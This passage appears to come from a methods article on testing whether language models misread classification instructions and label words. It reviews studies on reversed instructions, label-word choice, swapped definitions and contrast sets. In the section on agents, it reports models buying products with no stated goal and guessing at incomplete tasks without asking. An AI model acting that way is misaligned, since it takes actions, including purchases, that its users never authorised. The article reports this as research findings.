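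One prompt asked whether the first text had the same meaning as the second. People scored 0% when their answers were marked as if the task were inference, meaning that everyone followed the instruction. T0++ and GPT-4 both scored 100%. This comes close to a clear case of misreading, since people understood the instruction and the models' wrong answers were all correct for inference. But this prompt had only five text pairs, and for all of them the right answer was "no" for meaning and "yes" for inference. A model that tended to answer "yes" would have produced the same result.

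The human benchmark is noisy as well. Only 238 of the 504 workers answered both control questions about the unrelated tasks correctly, and those who did followed the misleading prompts even more closely. In a small pilot study, students answered 32 questions in a row. One student judging grammar noticed that nearly all the sentences were grammatical and began to suspect that "grammar" also covered whether the statement was true given the text. So people can also shift to a different task when the one they were given seems pointless.

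A separate experiment suggests that familiar wording can matter more than correct wording. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* tested the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on seven datasets. Some instructions came from the model's training but belonged to a different task with the same answer format. Others described the right task in wording the model had not seen in training. On average, the model did better with the familiar but wrong instructions. It may recognize from a familiar instruction what kind of answer to produce, then work out the rest from the input and the answer options.

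### Asking for answers that conflict with a familiar task

These models are all from 2023 or earlier. A newer experiment uses instructions that are harder to mistake for an accident. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave models three ordinary tasks and then asked for something other than the usual answer:

- For multiple-choice questions, the model had to pick an incorrect option.
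- For texts with a positive or negative sentiment, it had to give the opposite label.
- For arithmetic word problems, it had to return twice the correct answer.

Only the opening line of the prompt changed, while the input stayed the same. A model that keeps giving its usual answer has not followed the new instruction.

Counting the usual answers isn't enough, though, because a weak model that can't solve the problem won't give the usual answer either. It would look obedient when it was only incompetent. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore count only the items that the model gets right when asked normally. Their *Instruction-Following Failure Rate* (IFFR) is

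$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{\,\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\,\text{s}} = y)$$

where $y$ is the usual correct answer, $\hat{y}^{\,\text{s}}$ is the model's answer to the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{\,\text{ns}}$ is its answer to the non-standard one. If a model correctly labels 80 texts and still gives the true label for 60 of them when asked for the opposite, its IFFR is 75%.

They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family from Alibaba, on three datasets per task, with three phrasings of each instruction. The table gives average percentages over each task's three datasets, calculated from their results.

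| Parameters | Multiple choice: accuracy | Multiple choice: IFFR | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: IFFR | Arithmetic: accuracy | Arithmetic: IFFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 64.2 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 95.7 | 23.7 | 60.6 |
| 2 billion | 78.0 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 | 23.3 |
| 4 billion | 89.5 | 49.2 | 91.3 | 32.9 | 69.4 | 25.0 |
| 9 billion | 93.1 | 20.3 | 91.2 | 42.4 | 79.7 | 5.2 |
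| 27 billion | 96.5 | 2.0 | 93.9 | 4.6 | 95.9 | 8.3 |

The difference between the two abilities is clearest for sentiment. All five models have about the same accuracy on the normal task, but when the instruction changes, the smallest almost never reverses its answer and the largest almost always does.

Results can vary widely with phrasing, and the larger model does not always do better. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average IFFR of 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three phrasings, so it must have complied almost completely with at least one phrasing and hardly at all with another. On one of the arithmetic datasets, the 27-billion-parameter model failed 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

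The same IFFR means different things in different tasks. A model that guessed at random would have an IFFR of 50% on sentiment, 25% on multiple choice, and close to zero on arithmetic, where a random number is unlikely to be the original answer. On arithmetic, a model that tried to double the answer and got it wrong would also not be counted as failing. This may partly explain why small models appear to follow instructions better on arithmetic.

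It is also uncertain whether the small models disregarded the instruction. For the sentiment and multiple-choice tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina read the answer from the model's first token, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. To reverse a label, the model had to work out the true sentiment and flip it before producing any text. A small model might understand the instruction and still fail to do this. A useful control would be to give the model the true label and ask only for its opposite.

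These results cover one model family, up to 27 billion parameters, and do not include frontier models, the most capable systems available. The low failure rates at 27 billion suggest that larger models would handle such simple reversals, but this is an extrapolation. Farajidizaji and Raina also cite a 2025 study by Murthy and colleagues, in which even large instruction-tuned models sometimes failed to follow simple instructions to modify their answers.

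### Replacing the task while an agent is at work

When a model is partway through a task, its input contains more besides the instruction that can influence what it does next. A *language agent* is a program in which a model carries out a task one action at a time and sees the result of each action. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents in three simulated environments, ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping).

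They took moments from recorded runs and replaced the task description, leaving the history, the current situation and the available actions as they were. They chose new tasks for which the next action in the recording would be wrong, and replayed the environment to check that the new task was still achievable. For example, if the recorded agent chose blue on a product page, the new task might ask for red. *Source-action persistence* is the share of responses in which the model takes the recorded action anyway:

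$$A_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{responses that repeat the recorded action}}{\text{all sampled responses}}$$

Liu and colleagues measured this on 458 pairs of tasks while fine-tuning seven open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) on recorded runs. The table gives persistence in percent after 20 and 800 training steps.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.6 → 21.1 | 2.4 → 10.2 | 10.3 → 8.6 |
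| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 → 14.3 | 1.6 → 6.6 | 5.5 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.7 → 15.3 | 2.7 → 7.8 | 5.9 → 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 7.2 → 14.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.4 → 37.9 | 3.7 → 13.3 | 4.1 → 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1 → 42.9 | 1.8 → 16.3 | 3.4 → 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 → 55.0 | 8.6 → 33.1 | 1.9 → 22.9 |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 cases. It was mostly even lower before any fine-tuning, but that comparison is less fair because a response without a readable action counts as not repeating the recorded one. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned can therefore score low by getting the format wrong.

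Larger size did not clearly help here. Qwen3-32B ended with higher persistence than Qwen3-8B in all three environments, whereas IFFR fell steeply with size in the other experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the contrast, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks may well undo some of the benefit of a larger model.

Liu and colleagues suggest a reason for the rise. In the training data, the task description always fits the recorded action, and the situation alone often makes that action predictable. A model can learn to press "buy" once it has selected every option on a product page, without checking what the customer wanted. The models' attention to the task description fell over the same training steps.

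Instruction-tuned models may also perform well without using the meaning of an instruction. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) removed the meaning from task definitions and kept only the information about allowed outputs. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, performance stayed comparable. In the congestion charge prompt, the list "support, oppose or neither" might therefore account for much of the performance that the researcher attributes to the question.

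Getting the model to repeat the task doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before every action, but persistence still rose. In one response, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding into a drawer. Asking a model to explain its instructions is therefore a poor check on whether it will follow them.

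A different training method penalised the model if the recorded response became relatively too likely under a similar but different task. This reduced persistence in Qwen3-8B and raised its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%.

Neither the persistence results nor the IFFR results include a frontier model, but Liu and colleagues ran other tests on GPT-5.6-Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model from July 2026. They replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and told the model it could either act or ask the user a question. It acted in 81% of responses in ALFWorld, 37% in ScienceWorld and 95% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when the next step was obvious from the situation, and 28.9% of the time when there was still a choice to make.

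Acting without a task isn't always a mistake, since opening a cupboard may be useful whatever the goal is, but buying something is harder to defend. In one WebShop run, the smaller Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that it had no stated goal and that it must have chosen grey curtains earlier for a reason, then bought them. Like people given irrelevant prompts, the model inferred a plausible task from the context, but unlike them it could have responded with a question.

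The more worrying result for GPT-5.6-Sol came from incomplete tasks. In ScienceWorld, the researchers removed details such as which box an object should go in. The model completed 84% of the full tasks but only 52% of the incomplete ones, although it could have asked for the missing detail. In 59 of the 62 runs that failed only when the task was incomplete, it never asked. This shows that a strong model may guess when its instructions are incomplete, but not that it would disregard a complete and clear instruction.

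### Which task did the model perform instead?

If an answer stays the same when a new instruction calls for a different one, the change of instruction did not have its intended effect, but the unchanged answer doesn't show which task the model performed. T0++ scored 74% on inference when asked about sentiment, but it may not have been judging inference. A model that answered yes whenever the words overlapped could also do well, because texts that follow from one another tend to share words. Webson and Pavlick doubted that shortcuts explained everything, because one of their models did reasonably well on a dataset designed to catch such shortcuts. However, that model had been trained on inference examples, so the check doesn't cover T0++ answering a question about sentiment.

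An average score can also come from a mixture of behaviors. If T0++ had judged inference at its usual 82% accuracy on three quarters of the pairs and reported tone on the rest, it would have scored about 74% as well.

The arithmetic task is more informative because its answers are specific. A model that returns exactly 36 when the changed instruction calls for twice that number has almost certainly solved the original problem. Most stance studies have only two or three possible labels, so many different tasks lead to the same answer. Suppose a model labels the post about the birds "support" when asked for the author's position. It gives the same label when asked whether the post is a complaint about traffic, where "support" means yes and "oppose" means no. The model could be reporting stance or tone, or it could just be biased toward the word "support".

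## Experiments that change the label words or their definitions

A researcher can test how much the word "support" affects a model's answer by changing the word, or its definition in the prompt, while keeping the post the same. Suppose the researcher adds the sentence "Support means that the author wants the charge to stay, however angry the post sounds" to the congestion charge prompt. The model then has two sources for the meaning of "support", this definition and the uses of the word in its training data. If the two imply different labels for a post, as they may for the one about the spineless council, the model's answer shows which had more influence.

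### Asking for "negative" when the text is positive

The bluntest version of this experiment gives label words the opposite of their usual meaning. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, told models to answer "negative" for positive film reviews and "positive" for negative ones. A *verbalizer* is the rule that assigns an output word to each class, and they varied it on nine datasets with two classes each. For film reviews, the rules looked like this:

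| Kind of rule | Answer for a positive review | Answer for a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | "positive", "1" or "yes" | "negative", "0" or "no" |
| Neutral | an unrelated word, such as "lake" | another unrelated word, such as "river" |
| Unnatural | "negative", "0" or "no" | "positive", "1" or "yes" |

Small models did worse with neutral label words, such as "lake", than with natural ones, but the gap almost disappeared for the strongest OpenAI models of the time. Ordinary English doesn't connect "lake" with a good review, so those models must have used the rule in the prompt.

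GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower with unnatural rules than with natural ones, and ChatGPT scored 11.8 points lower. Two other model families, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, scored well below 50% with unnatural rules. This is stronger evidence that they ignored the reversed rule than a score of 50% would be, because guessing also gives 50%. A model that normally labels 90% of reviews correctly would score 10% if it ignored the reversed rule.

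Li, Yan and colleagues report that even ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored about 50% on average when the rule swapped the class names. They also report that large models reversed sentiment labels very well, so the models weren't guessing on every task.

These results no longer reflect what models can do. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that Farajidizaji and Raina tested in 2026 reversed more than 95% of the sentiment labels it had right. The neutral words are still useful. The congestion charge researcher could ask for "lake" if the author wants the charge and "river" if the author does not. If a model labels the angry supporter correctly with these words but not with "support" and "oppose", the label words were probably causing the misreading.

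### Choosing between near-synonyms

Researchers have to choose between label words like "agree", "support" and "favour". In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) used nine English stance datasets to test how much this choice matters. They kept the prompt the same and changed only the permitted answers. They took synonyms from a lexical database and from Claude, then removed unsuitable ones by hand, which left 31 to 248 sets of label words per dataset.

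The table shows results for Flan-T5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, except for RumourEval, where the researchers used a weighted score that depends mostly on the "support" and "deny" classes.

| Dataset | Original label words | Score | Best label words | Score | Score with the worst words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCD | for, against | 63.1 | pro, con | 77.6 | 44.9 |
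| Perspectrum | support, undermine | 93.9 | validate, refute | 94.0 | 83.6 |
| Snopes | agree, refute | 74.6 | affirm, refute | 80.9 | 57.6 |
| IBM-CS | pro, con | 93.9 | endorse, deny | 96.0 | 80.7 |
| VAST | pro, con, neutral | 31.1 | confirm, dispute, neither | 49.6 | 15.5 |
| Emergent | for, against, observing | 64.9 | endorse, reject, neutral | 74.3 | 48.7 |
| SemEval-2016 | favour, against, neither | 46.7 | accept, reject, neutral | 70.6 | 16.6 |
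| RumourEval | support, deny, query, comment | 38.1 | confirm, reject, question, neutral | 76.1 | 28.1 |
| ARC | agree, disagree, discuss, unrelated | 49.3 | affirm, refute, discuss, unrelated | 68.5 | 35.8 |

The best and worst label words were more than 10 points apart on every dataset, including for the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Some of the gap is luck, because which of the 248 sets scores best depends partly on the one sample of texts used, but luck is unlikely to explain a score that doubles.

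Label sets containing "support" did not always score badly. On Perspectrum, "support" and "undermine" scored almost as well as the best pair, but on RumourEval the set containing "support" scored half as high as the best set. The sets differ in several words at once, so comparing "agree, disagree" with "support, oppose" wouldn't show which word caused a difference in score.

The label words that work best are often not the ones a person would pick. On VAST, the model did much better with "confirm" and "dispute" than with "pro" and "con", even though it is odd to say that a comment "confirms" a topic such as guns on campus. "Confirm" and "dispute" sound more like labels for evidence than for opinions, but if the model had read them that way, it would probably have done worse with them.

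Some label words made the model give the same answer to nearly everything. When the options for the SemEval tweets were "support", "deny" and "neither", Flan-T5-xl almost always chose "support". No plausible reading of the question makes nearly every tweet supportive, so this is a bias towards a word and not a misreading. If three classes are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer has an F1 of 50% for that class and zero for the other two, for an average of 16.7%. The worst score on these tweets was 16.6%.

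Reordering the options or spelling out the labels, for example as "agree with the claim", usually mattered less than changing the label words, but each sometimes made a difference of 20 points or more.

### Picking label words without labelled data

With enough hand-labelled texts, a researcher could try many label words and keep the best. Li, Zhao and Scarton propose a method, LOADS, that needs only unlabelled texts. It relies on the model's *neurons*, the individual values that a layer computes while processing a token. Li and colleagues noticed that label words that gave good results tended to produce fewer extreme values in the last layer.

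They measure this with kurtosis, where $N$ stands for the neuron values and $\mu$ for their mean:

$$\text{Kurtosis}[N] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(N-\mu)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(N-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

The fourth power gives heavy weight to values far from the mean, so a few neurons with extreme values are enough to raise the kurtosis. LOADS runs the model on 100 unlabelled texts with each candidate set of label words. It records the neuron values as the model produces the first token of its answer, averages the kurtosis over the texts, and picks the set with the lowest average.

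Lower kurtosis usually went with better performance, but the relationship was loose. Across nine stance datasets and three models, the correlation was negative in 25 of 27 cases and ranged from −0.60 to +0.24. On separate test texts, and with two more models added, the label words LOADS selected performed better than the original ones in 34 of 45 cases and worse in 10. Llama 3's score rose from 34.2% to 58.7% on Emergent, while the largest Flan-T5 model's score fell from 76.0% to 61.6% on SCD.

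The label words LOADS chose depended more on the model than on the dataset. For Llama 3, it chose "endorse" and "deny" on all the stance datasets, but it often chose different words for other models. Li, Zhao and Scarton suggest that the choice may reflect a model's internal understanding of the task. If so, a label word could work well because it fits the model's idea of stance. Kurtosis can't confirm this, because a model that reliably reported tone might also have few extreme neurons. LOADS can therefore raise a score without showing whether it has corrected a misreading.

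### Labels with no meaning to misread

Scores can also change when the labels have no relevant meaning. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They labelled the four options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and told the models to respond with only the label. Only an exact match with the right label counted as correct.

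| | A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | I, II, III, IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 42.2 | 63.1 | 32.6 |
| Models below the 25% expected from guessing | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average accuracy with the text of the options removed (%) | 13.9 | 23.3 | 13.0 |

The smaller Phi-3 model scored 64% with numbers and 0.03% with letters. It could clearly answer many of the questions, and even random letters would have scored about 25%, so it must have been writing something other than a bare letter, perhaps the letter followed by the text of the option. Three worked examples brought no significant improvement on average. The change of labels hardly affected some models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, stayed between 78.7% and 79.9%.

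Lim and Lim conclude that models struggle with very simple instructions, which is fair if an instruction to give only the label counts as one. However, these are format errors, and a label like "A" could not be mistaken for a different task. A drop in performance after the label words change is therefore weak evidence about how models interpret those words, unless the researcher has checked that the replies are valid labels. In the stance experiments with synonyms, more than 95% of replies were valid labels.

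### Swapping the definitions

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, kept the label words but rearranged their definitions. One of their datasets, e-SNLI, labels pairs of sentences "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), "contradiction" or "neutral". Three definitions can be matched to three labels in six ways, only one of which is correct. They compared the Matthews correlation under the correct arrangement with the average under the other five.

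| Model | e-SNLI: right → wrong | Wellness topics: right → wrong | Hate speech: right → wrong | Fact-checking: right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.09 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

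GPT-4's score of 0.74 with rearranged definitions means that it mostly ignored them, because the researchers compared its answers with the original labels. In their opening example, Llama 3 picks whichever label carries the definition of "neutral", and they call this a misclassification when that label isn't "neutral". If they had marked answers by the rearranged definitions, 0.74 would mean that GPT-4 nearly always obeyed them.

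We can work out what full obedience would have scored. The GPT-4 sample had 500 items per label. When the three classes are equally common, and the model uses the three labels equally often, the Matthews correlation depends only on the accuracy $a$:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{3a - 1}{2}$$

Now imagine a model that makes no mistakes and always follows the definitions in the prompt:

| Wrong arrangement | How many | Answers that match the original label | MCC |
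|---|---|---|---|
| Two definitions swap places, one stays | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All three definitions move | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

The average is

$$\frac{3 \times 0 + 2 \times (-0.5)}{5} = -0.2$$

If GPT-4's mistakes fall evenly on the other two labels, its expected score would be about −0.17 (−0.2 × 0.83) if it always followed the rearranged definitions, and 0.83 if it ignored them. Its actual score was 0.74, about 9% of the way down from 0.83 to −0.17. Some of that drop may come from confusion rather than from following the definitions, so GPT-4 probably followed them in fewer than one case in ten.

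This helps resolve an apparent contradiction in the paper. In the abstract, Mohammadi and colleagues stress that models often fall back on internal knowledge, particularly in general tasks, but in discussing the scores they write that models generally prioritise the definitions in the prompt. The drop from 0.83 to 0.74 shows that the definitions had some effect, but GPT-4 on e-SNLI still clearly relied more on the labels' usual meanings, as the abstract suggests. On hate speech, which also has three labels, the same calculation puts GPT-4 about 30% of the way to fully following the prompt's definitions. This fits their view that definitions matter more in specialised tasks, though confusion would also lower a model's score.

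Calling GPT-4's behaviour a misreading would be harsh. The e-SNLI definitions contain the label words themselves, for instance "if the premise entails the hypothesis" for entailment. After a swap, the prompt might give that definition for "neutral" and define "entailment" as the case where neither entailment nor contradiction holds. Many people would assume the researcher had made a mistake. When all the definitions were plainly wrong, GPT-4 declined to answer, which seems sensible.

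Mohammadi and colleagues also ran a subtler test, closer to what happens in research, in which they gave GPT-4 slightly wrong definitions. In one, entailment required only that the second sentence was *possibly* true. Many neutral pairs meet that condition, so following this definition should have lowered GPT-4's score against the original labels, but the score stayed at 0.83. A researcher who defined a familiar label in a slightly unusual sense might therefore have had no effect on GPT-4's answers.

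The smaller differences in these results are less reliable. With correct definitions, GPT-4 scored 0.35, 0.38 and 0.46 on the wellness dataset in three of the paper's experiments, so variation in the set-up alone can change scores by as much as many of the effects. The results also come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Plausible definitions from the wrong dataset

Researchers are more likely to supply a reasonable definition that doesn't quite match their data than to swap two opposites. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested the effect of such mismatched definitions on nine models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, using five datasets of toxic or hateful comments. Each model labelled 1,000 comments per dataset under several prompts. One prompt named only the task, another added the dataset's own definition, and others used definitions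 from elsewhere. The models also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The definitions differ mainly in how much they cover. A narrow one counts only attacks on people for traits such as race or religion, while a broad one counts anything rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. In the table, a positive bias means the models applied the "toxic" label too often by the dataset's own standard. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

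| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Labels changed from the bare prompt | Bias | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0 | 11.3 | reference | 88.1 |
| Hate speech, Fox News comments (narrow) | 82.6 | 17.5 | −7.2 | 90.6 |
| Hate speech, Twitter (narrow) | 78.5 | 23.1 | −12.1 | 88.1 |
| Toxicity, GameTox (medium) | 79.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 | 86.5 |
| Offensive language, OLID (medium) | 81.9 | 10.9 | +5.1 | 89.1 |
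| General toxicity (broad) | 81.1 | 9.2 | +8.8 | 85.0 |
| Gaming toxicity (broad) | 76.4 | 13.3 | +13.1 | 88.5 |

Unlike GPT-4 with the swapped labels, these models responded to the wrong definitions, labelling fewer comments as toxic under narrow definitions and more under broad ones. This is most likely because the definitions were compatible with the label words. "Toxic" can reasonably mean either hate speech or any rudeness, whereas "entailment" can't reasonably mean contradiction. The models and tasks also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

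We also don't know how completely the models followed the definitions. The Twitter definition changed 23% of the labels, but nobody relabelled the comments by that definition to show whether following it fully would have changed 23% or, say, 50%.

The model's stated confidence barely changed, averaging 87.0% with the bare prompt and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the various definitions. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, but they also say that the model need not know that a definition is wrong. The second point seems to me a correct reading of the numbers only if the user's definition is the standard, in which case high confidence is reasonable. Either way, researchers can't use stated confidence to detect a mismatch between the definition and the data.

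The Fox News definition's advantage over the datasets' own definitions, 82.6% against 82.0%, is weaker than it looks because the 82.6% average leaves out the Fox News comments. Those comments, for which the definition is the right one, are among the hardest to label.

### Errors that survive a better prompt

A better prompt often failed to correct mistakes. Casanova and colleagues define the *rescue rate* as the share of errors under the bare prompt that a fuller prompt corrects:

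$$\text{Rescue rate} = P(\text{correct with the new prompt} \mid \text{wrong with the bare prompt})$$

The correction rate was 34.8% overall, but 20.8% for errors the model had made with more than 90% confidence. The researchers call this resistance to correction *decision stickiness*. The overall rate includes prompts with wrong definitions, which would be expected to correct few errors, but the correct definition alone doesn't seem to have done better. It changed 11.3% of the labels and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With only two labels, each change either fixes an error or introduces one, so about 6.5 percentage points were fixes and 4.8 were new errors. The fixes amount to about a third of the original errors.

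Prompting the models repeatedly also corrected few errors. In a separate test, the researchers took errors from the bare prompt and added examples, then the correct definition, then a request to reconsider. This corrected 18.7% of the errors, and 8.5% of the confident ones. The models could see their earlier answers, which may have encouraged them to repeat themselves.

Sticky errors aren't necessarily misreadings. People disagree about what is toxic, so some human labels are debatable, and a model can understand the definition yet give a high-confidence answer that is marked wrong. Such cases count as failures of prompting in the rescue rate.

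### When a definition repairs a misreading

A definition can correct a misreading only if it separates the intended reading from the rival one. Liu and Shi's rules for the Kavanaugh tweets did this by telling the model when to disregard tone. Li, Zhao and Scarton tried simpler explanations on the label words that had done worst:

| Model | Dataset | Label words | Without explanation | With explanation |
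|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Snopes | supportive, opposed | 54.0 | 55.5 |
| Flan-T5-xl | Snopes | for, against | 57.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | Emergent | pro, con, neutral | 38.8 | 56.0 |
| Flan-T5-xl | Emergent | support, deny, neutral | 48.7 | 37.8 |

The explanation for Emergent specified which word the model should use if the headline "supports the claim". This adds information when the label is "pro", but it is circular when the label is "support". A model that took "supports" to mean "sounds positive" could follow the explanation exactly and make the same mistakes. It is therefore unsurprising that the explanation didn't help, though the circularity doesn't explain why the score fell by 11 points. "The author wants the charge to stay" would be a better definition because it doesn't use the ambiguous word.

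The definition also has to be compatible with the label word. If a researcher needs an unusual sense of "support", the swapping results suggest that using a different label, even a meaningless one, is safer than giving "support" a definition that contradicts its usual meaning.

For some concepts, examples help more than definitions. On two further tasks, detecting irony and telling opinions from facts, Casanova and colleagues found that definitions raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 68.5%, while four worked examples raised it to 78.8%. Models also differ in how closely their interpretation of a concept matches the researcher's. The same team asked each model to describe toxicity in its own words and measured how similar the description was to each dataset's definition. Models with closer descriptions tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences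 between datasets. This correlation is useful for choosing between models, but it is too weak to show that any one model interprets the task correctly.

A definition that fixes many errors can also introduce just as many. With the Twitter definition of hate speech, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 73.7% of its earlier errors but got 21.0% of its earlier correct answers wrong. At a starting accuracy of 78%, the model's average with the bare prompt, that means about 16 fixes and 16 new errors per 100 comments.

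## Testing a suspected misreading with inputs that separate two tasks

A researcher who already suspects that a model reports tone can test this without touching the instruction or the label words. The test relies on disagreement items, such as the posts by the angry supporter and the celebrating opponent. (Finding misreadings that nobody has suspected is harder and takes different methods.)

### Building the test

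The researcher first writes both readings as rules that two people would apply in the same way. For the congestion charge, the rules might be:

- Stance: answer "support" if the author wants the charge to exist, "oppose" if the author wants it gone, and "neither" if the post doesn't settle it.
- Tone: answer "support" if the post expresses mostly pleasant feelings, "oppose" if it expresses mostly unpleasant ones, and "neither" if it is flat or evenly mixed.

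The test needs posts for which the two rules give opposite answers, with about as many from angry supporters as from cheerful opponents. If all the posts came from angry supporters, a model that answered "oppose" to everything would match the tone rule every time. With equal numbers, it would match only half the time.

Small edits are an easy way to get such posts. The celebrating opponent wrote that the court had struck down the charge. Changing "struck down" to "upheld" makes the author a supporter but leaves the post just as cheerful. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend this kind of edit for test sets in general. A *contrast set* is a group of inputs that differ slightly from an existing test item, usually in a way that changes the right answer. In one of their stance examples, the argument that school uniforms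 emphasise social divisions is against the claim that pupils should wear uniforms. If the claim is changed to be that schools should ban uniforms, the same argument counts as in favour. The sentiment-word swaps described earlier instead changed the tone and kept the stance.

A model that labelled only the argument's tone would give the same answer before and after such an edit, so it would get exactly one item right in every pair. Gardner and colleagues therefore report *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. If all the edits were like the one about uniforms, the tone-only model's consistency would be zero. RoBERTa, a language model trained on this stance dataset, had an accuracy of 90.3% on the original test and 85.7% on the edited items, and its consistency was 78.8%.

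Items on which the two tasks give different answers may also just be harder, so people should be tested on them too. On the same stance dataset, people's scores fell from 91.5% to 90.3%, a much smaller drop than RoBERTa's. For the congestion charge, one group of people could label the posts by the stance rule and another by the tone rule, and the researcher would discard any post on which members of either group disagreed with each other. A third group should get the original prompt with no rules. If this group also reports tone, the prompt was unclear and the model did not misread it.

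Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the items, because doing so biases the set towards that model's quirks. In a test for misreading, keeping only the posts the model got wrong would also overstate how often it misreads the instruction. On most of their datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 50 edits would take at most two and a half hours.

Finally, the researcher runs the original instruction and counts how many answers match the stance rule, the tone rule or neither. The third count matters because a model can be wrong under both readings, as when it answers "neither" for an angry supporter.

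### What the counts can establish

Overall accuracy can hide a misreading. If 850 of 1,000 posts are agreement items, a model that responds only to tone and classifies it perfectly will score 85% overall but get all 150 disagreement items wrong.

Now suppose the researcher tests 50 disagreement items and 40 of the answers match the tone rule. The estimate is 80%, but 50 items is a small sample. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

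$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.8$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 67% to 89%. This rules out guessing among three labels, which would match the tone rule a third of the time, and always giving the same label, which would match it half the time. The interval is too wide to distinguish a model that follows tone 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time. With 120 matches out of 150, it would narrow to about 73% to 86%. Both calculations assume that the items are independent, which 50 edits of the same five posts would not be.

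The 80% applies only to disagreement items. If these make up 15% of the data, tone accounts for wrong labels on about 12% of all posts. This estimate assumes that the test items resemble the disagreement items in the data, which may not be true of edited posts.

### Running a clarified instruction

The model then gets the same posts with a second prompt that rules out reading the question as one about tone, for example by asking whether the author wants the charge to stay, regardless of how the post sounds. This prompt shouldn't also explain the local politics, because any improvement could then come from the extra knowledge, as it could have with Liu and Shi's prompt for the Kavanaugh tweets.

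The agreement items belong in this second run as well, because a model told to disregard tone may overcorrect and label every angry post "support", yet still do very well on the disagreement items. The table gives invented results for 50 items of each kind.

| Correct disagreement items, original → clarified | Correct agreement items, original → clarified | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 → 45 | 48 → 47 | The model misread the original instruction |
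| 10 → 11 | 48 → 48 | The model can't work out stance and falls back on tone, or it misread both prompts |
| 10 → 44 | 48 → 7 | The model now reverses the tone |
| 17 → 18 | 16 → 17 | The model is guessing |

When the clarification changes nothing, as in the second row, a question that avoids the word "support" may help. If the model correctly predicts whether the author would vote to abolish the charge, it can work out stance, and the problem lies in how it interprets the instruction.

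### Demonstrations that fit two tasks

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled version of this test that used worked examples. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations labelled "1" or "0", and either of two rules could explain all the labels. In one set-up, every "1" was a positive film review and every "0" a negative restaurant review, so the task could have been to classify sentiment or topic. The test texts were positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, for which the two rules give opposite labels.

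For a rule $h$, the researchers measured how often the model's label $f(x)$ matched the label that the rule would give:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

Here $D_{\text{test}}$ is the set of test texts, 1,200 in each experiment. Because there are only two labels and the rules always give different labels, the two accuracies add up to 100%.

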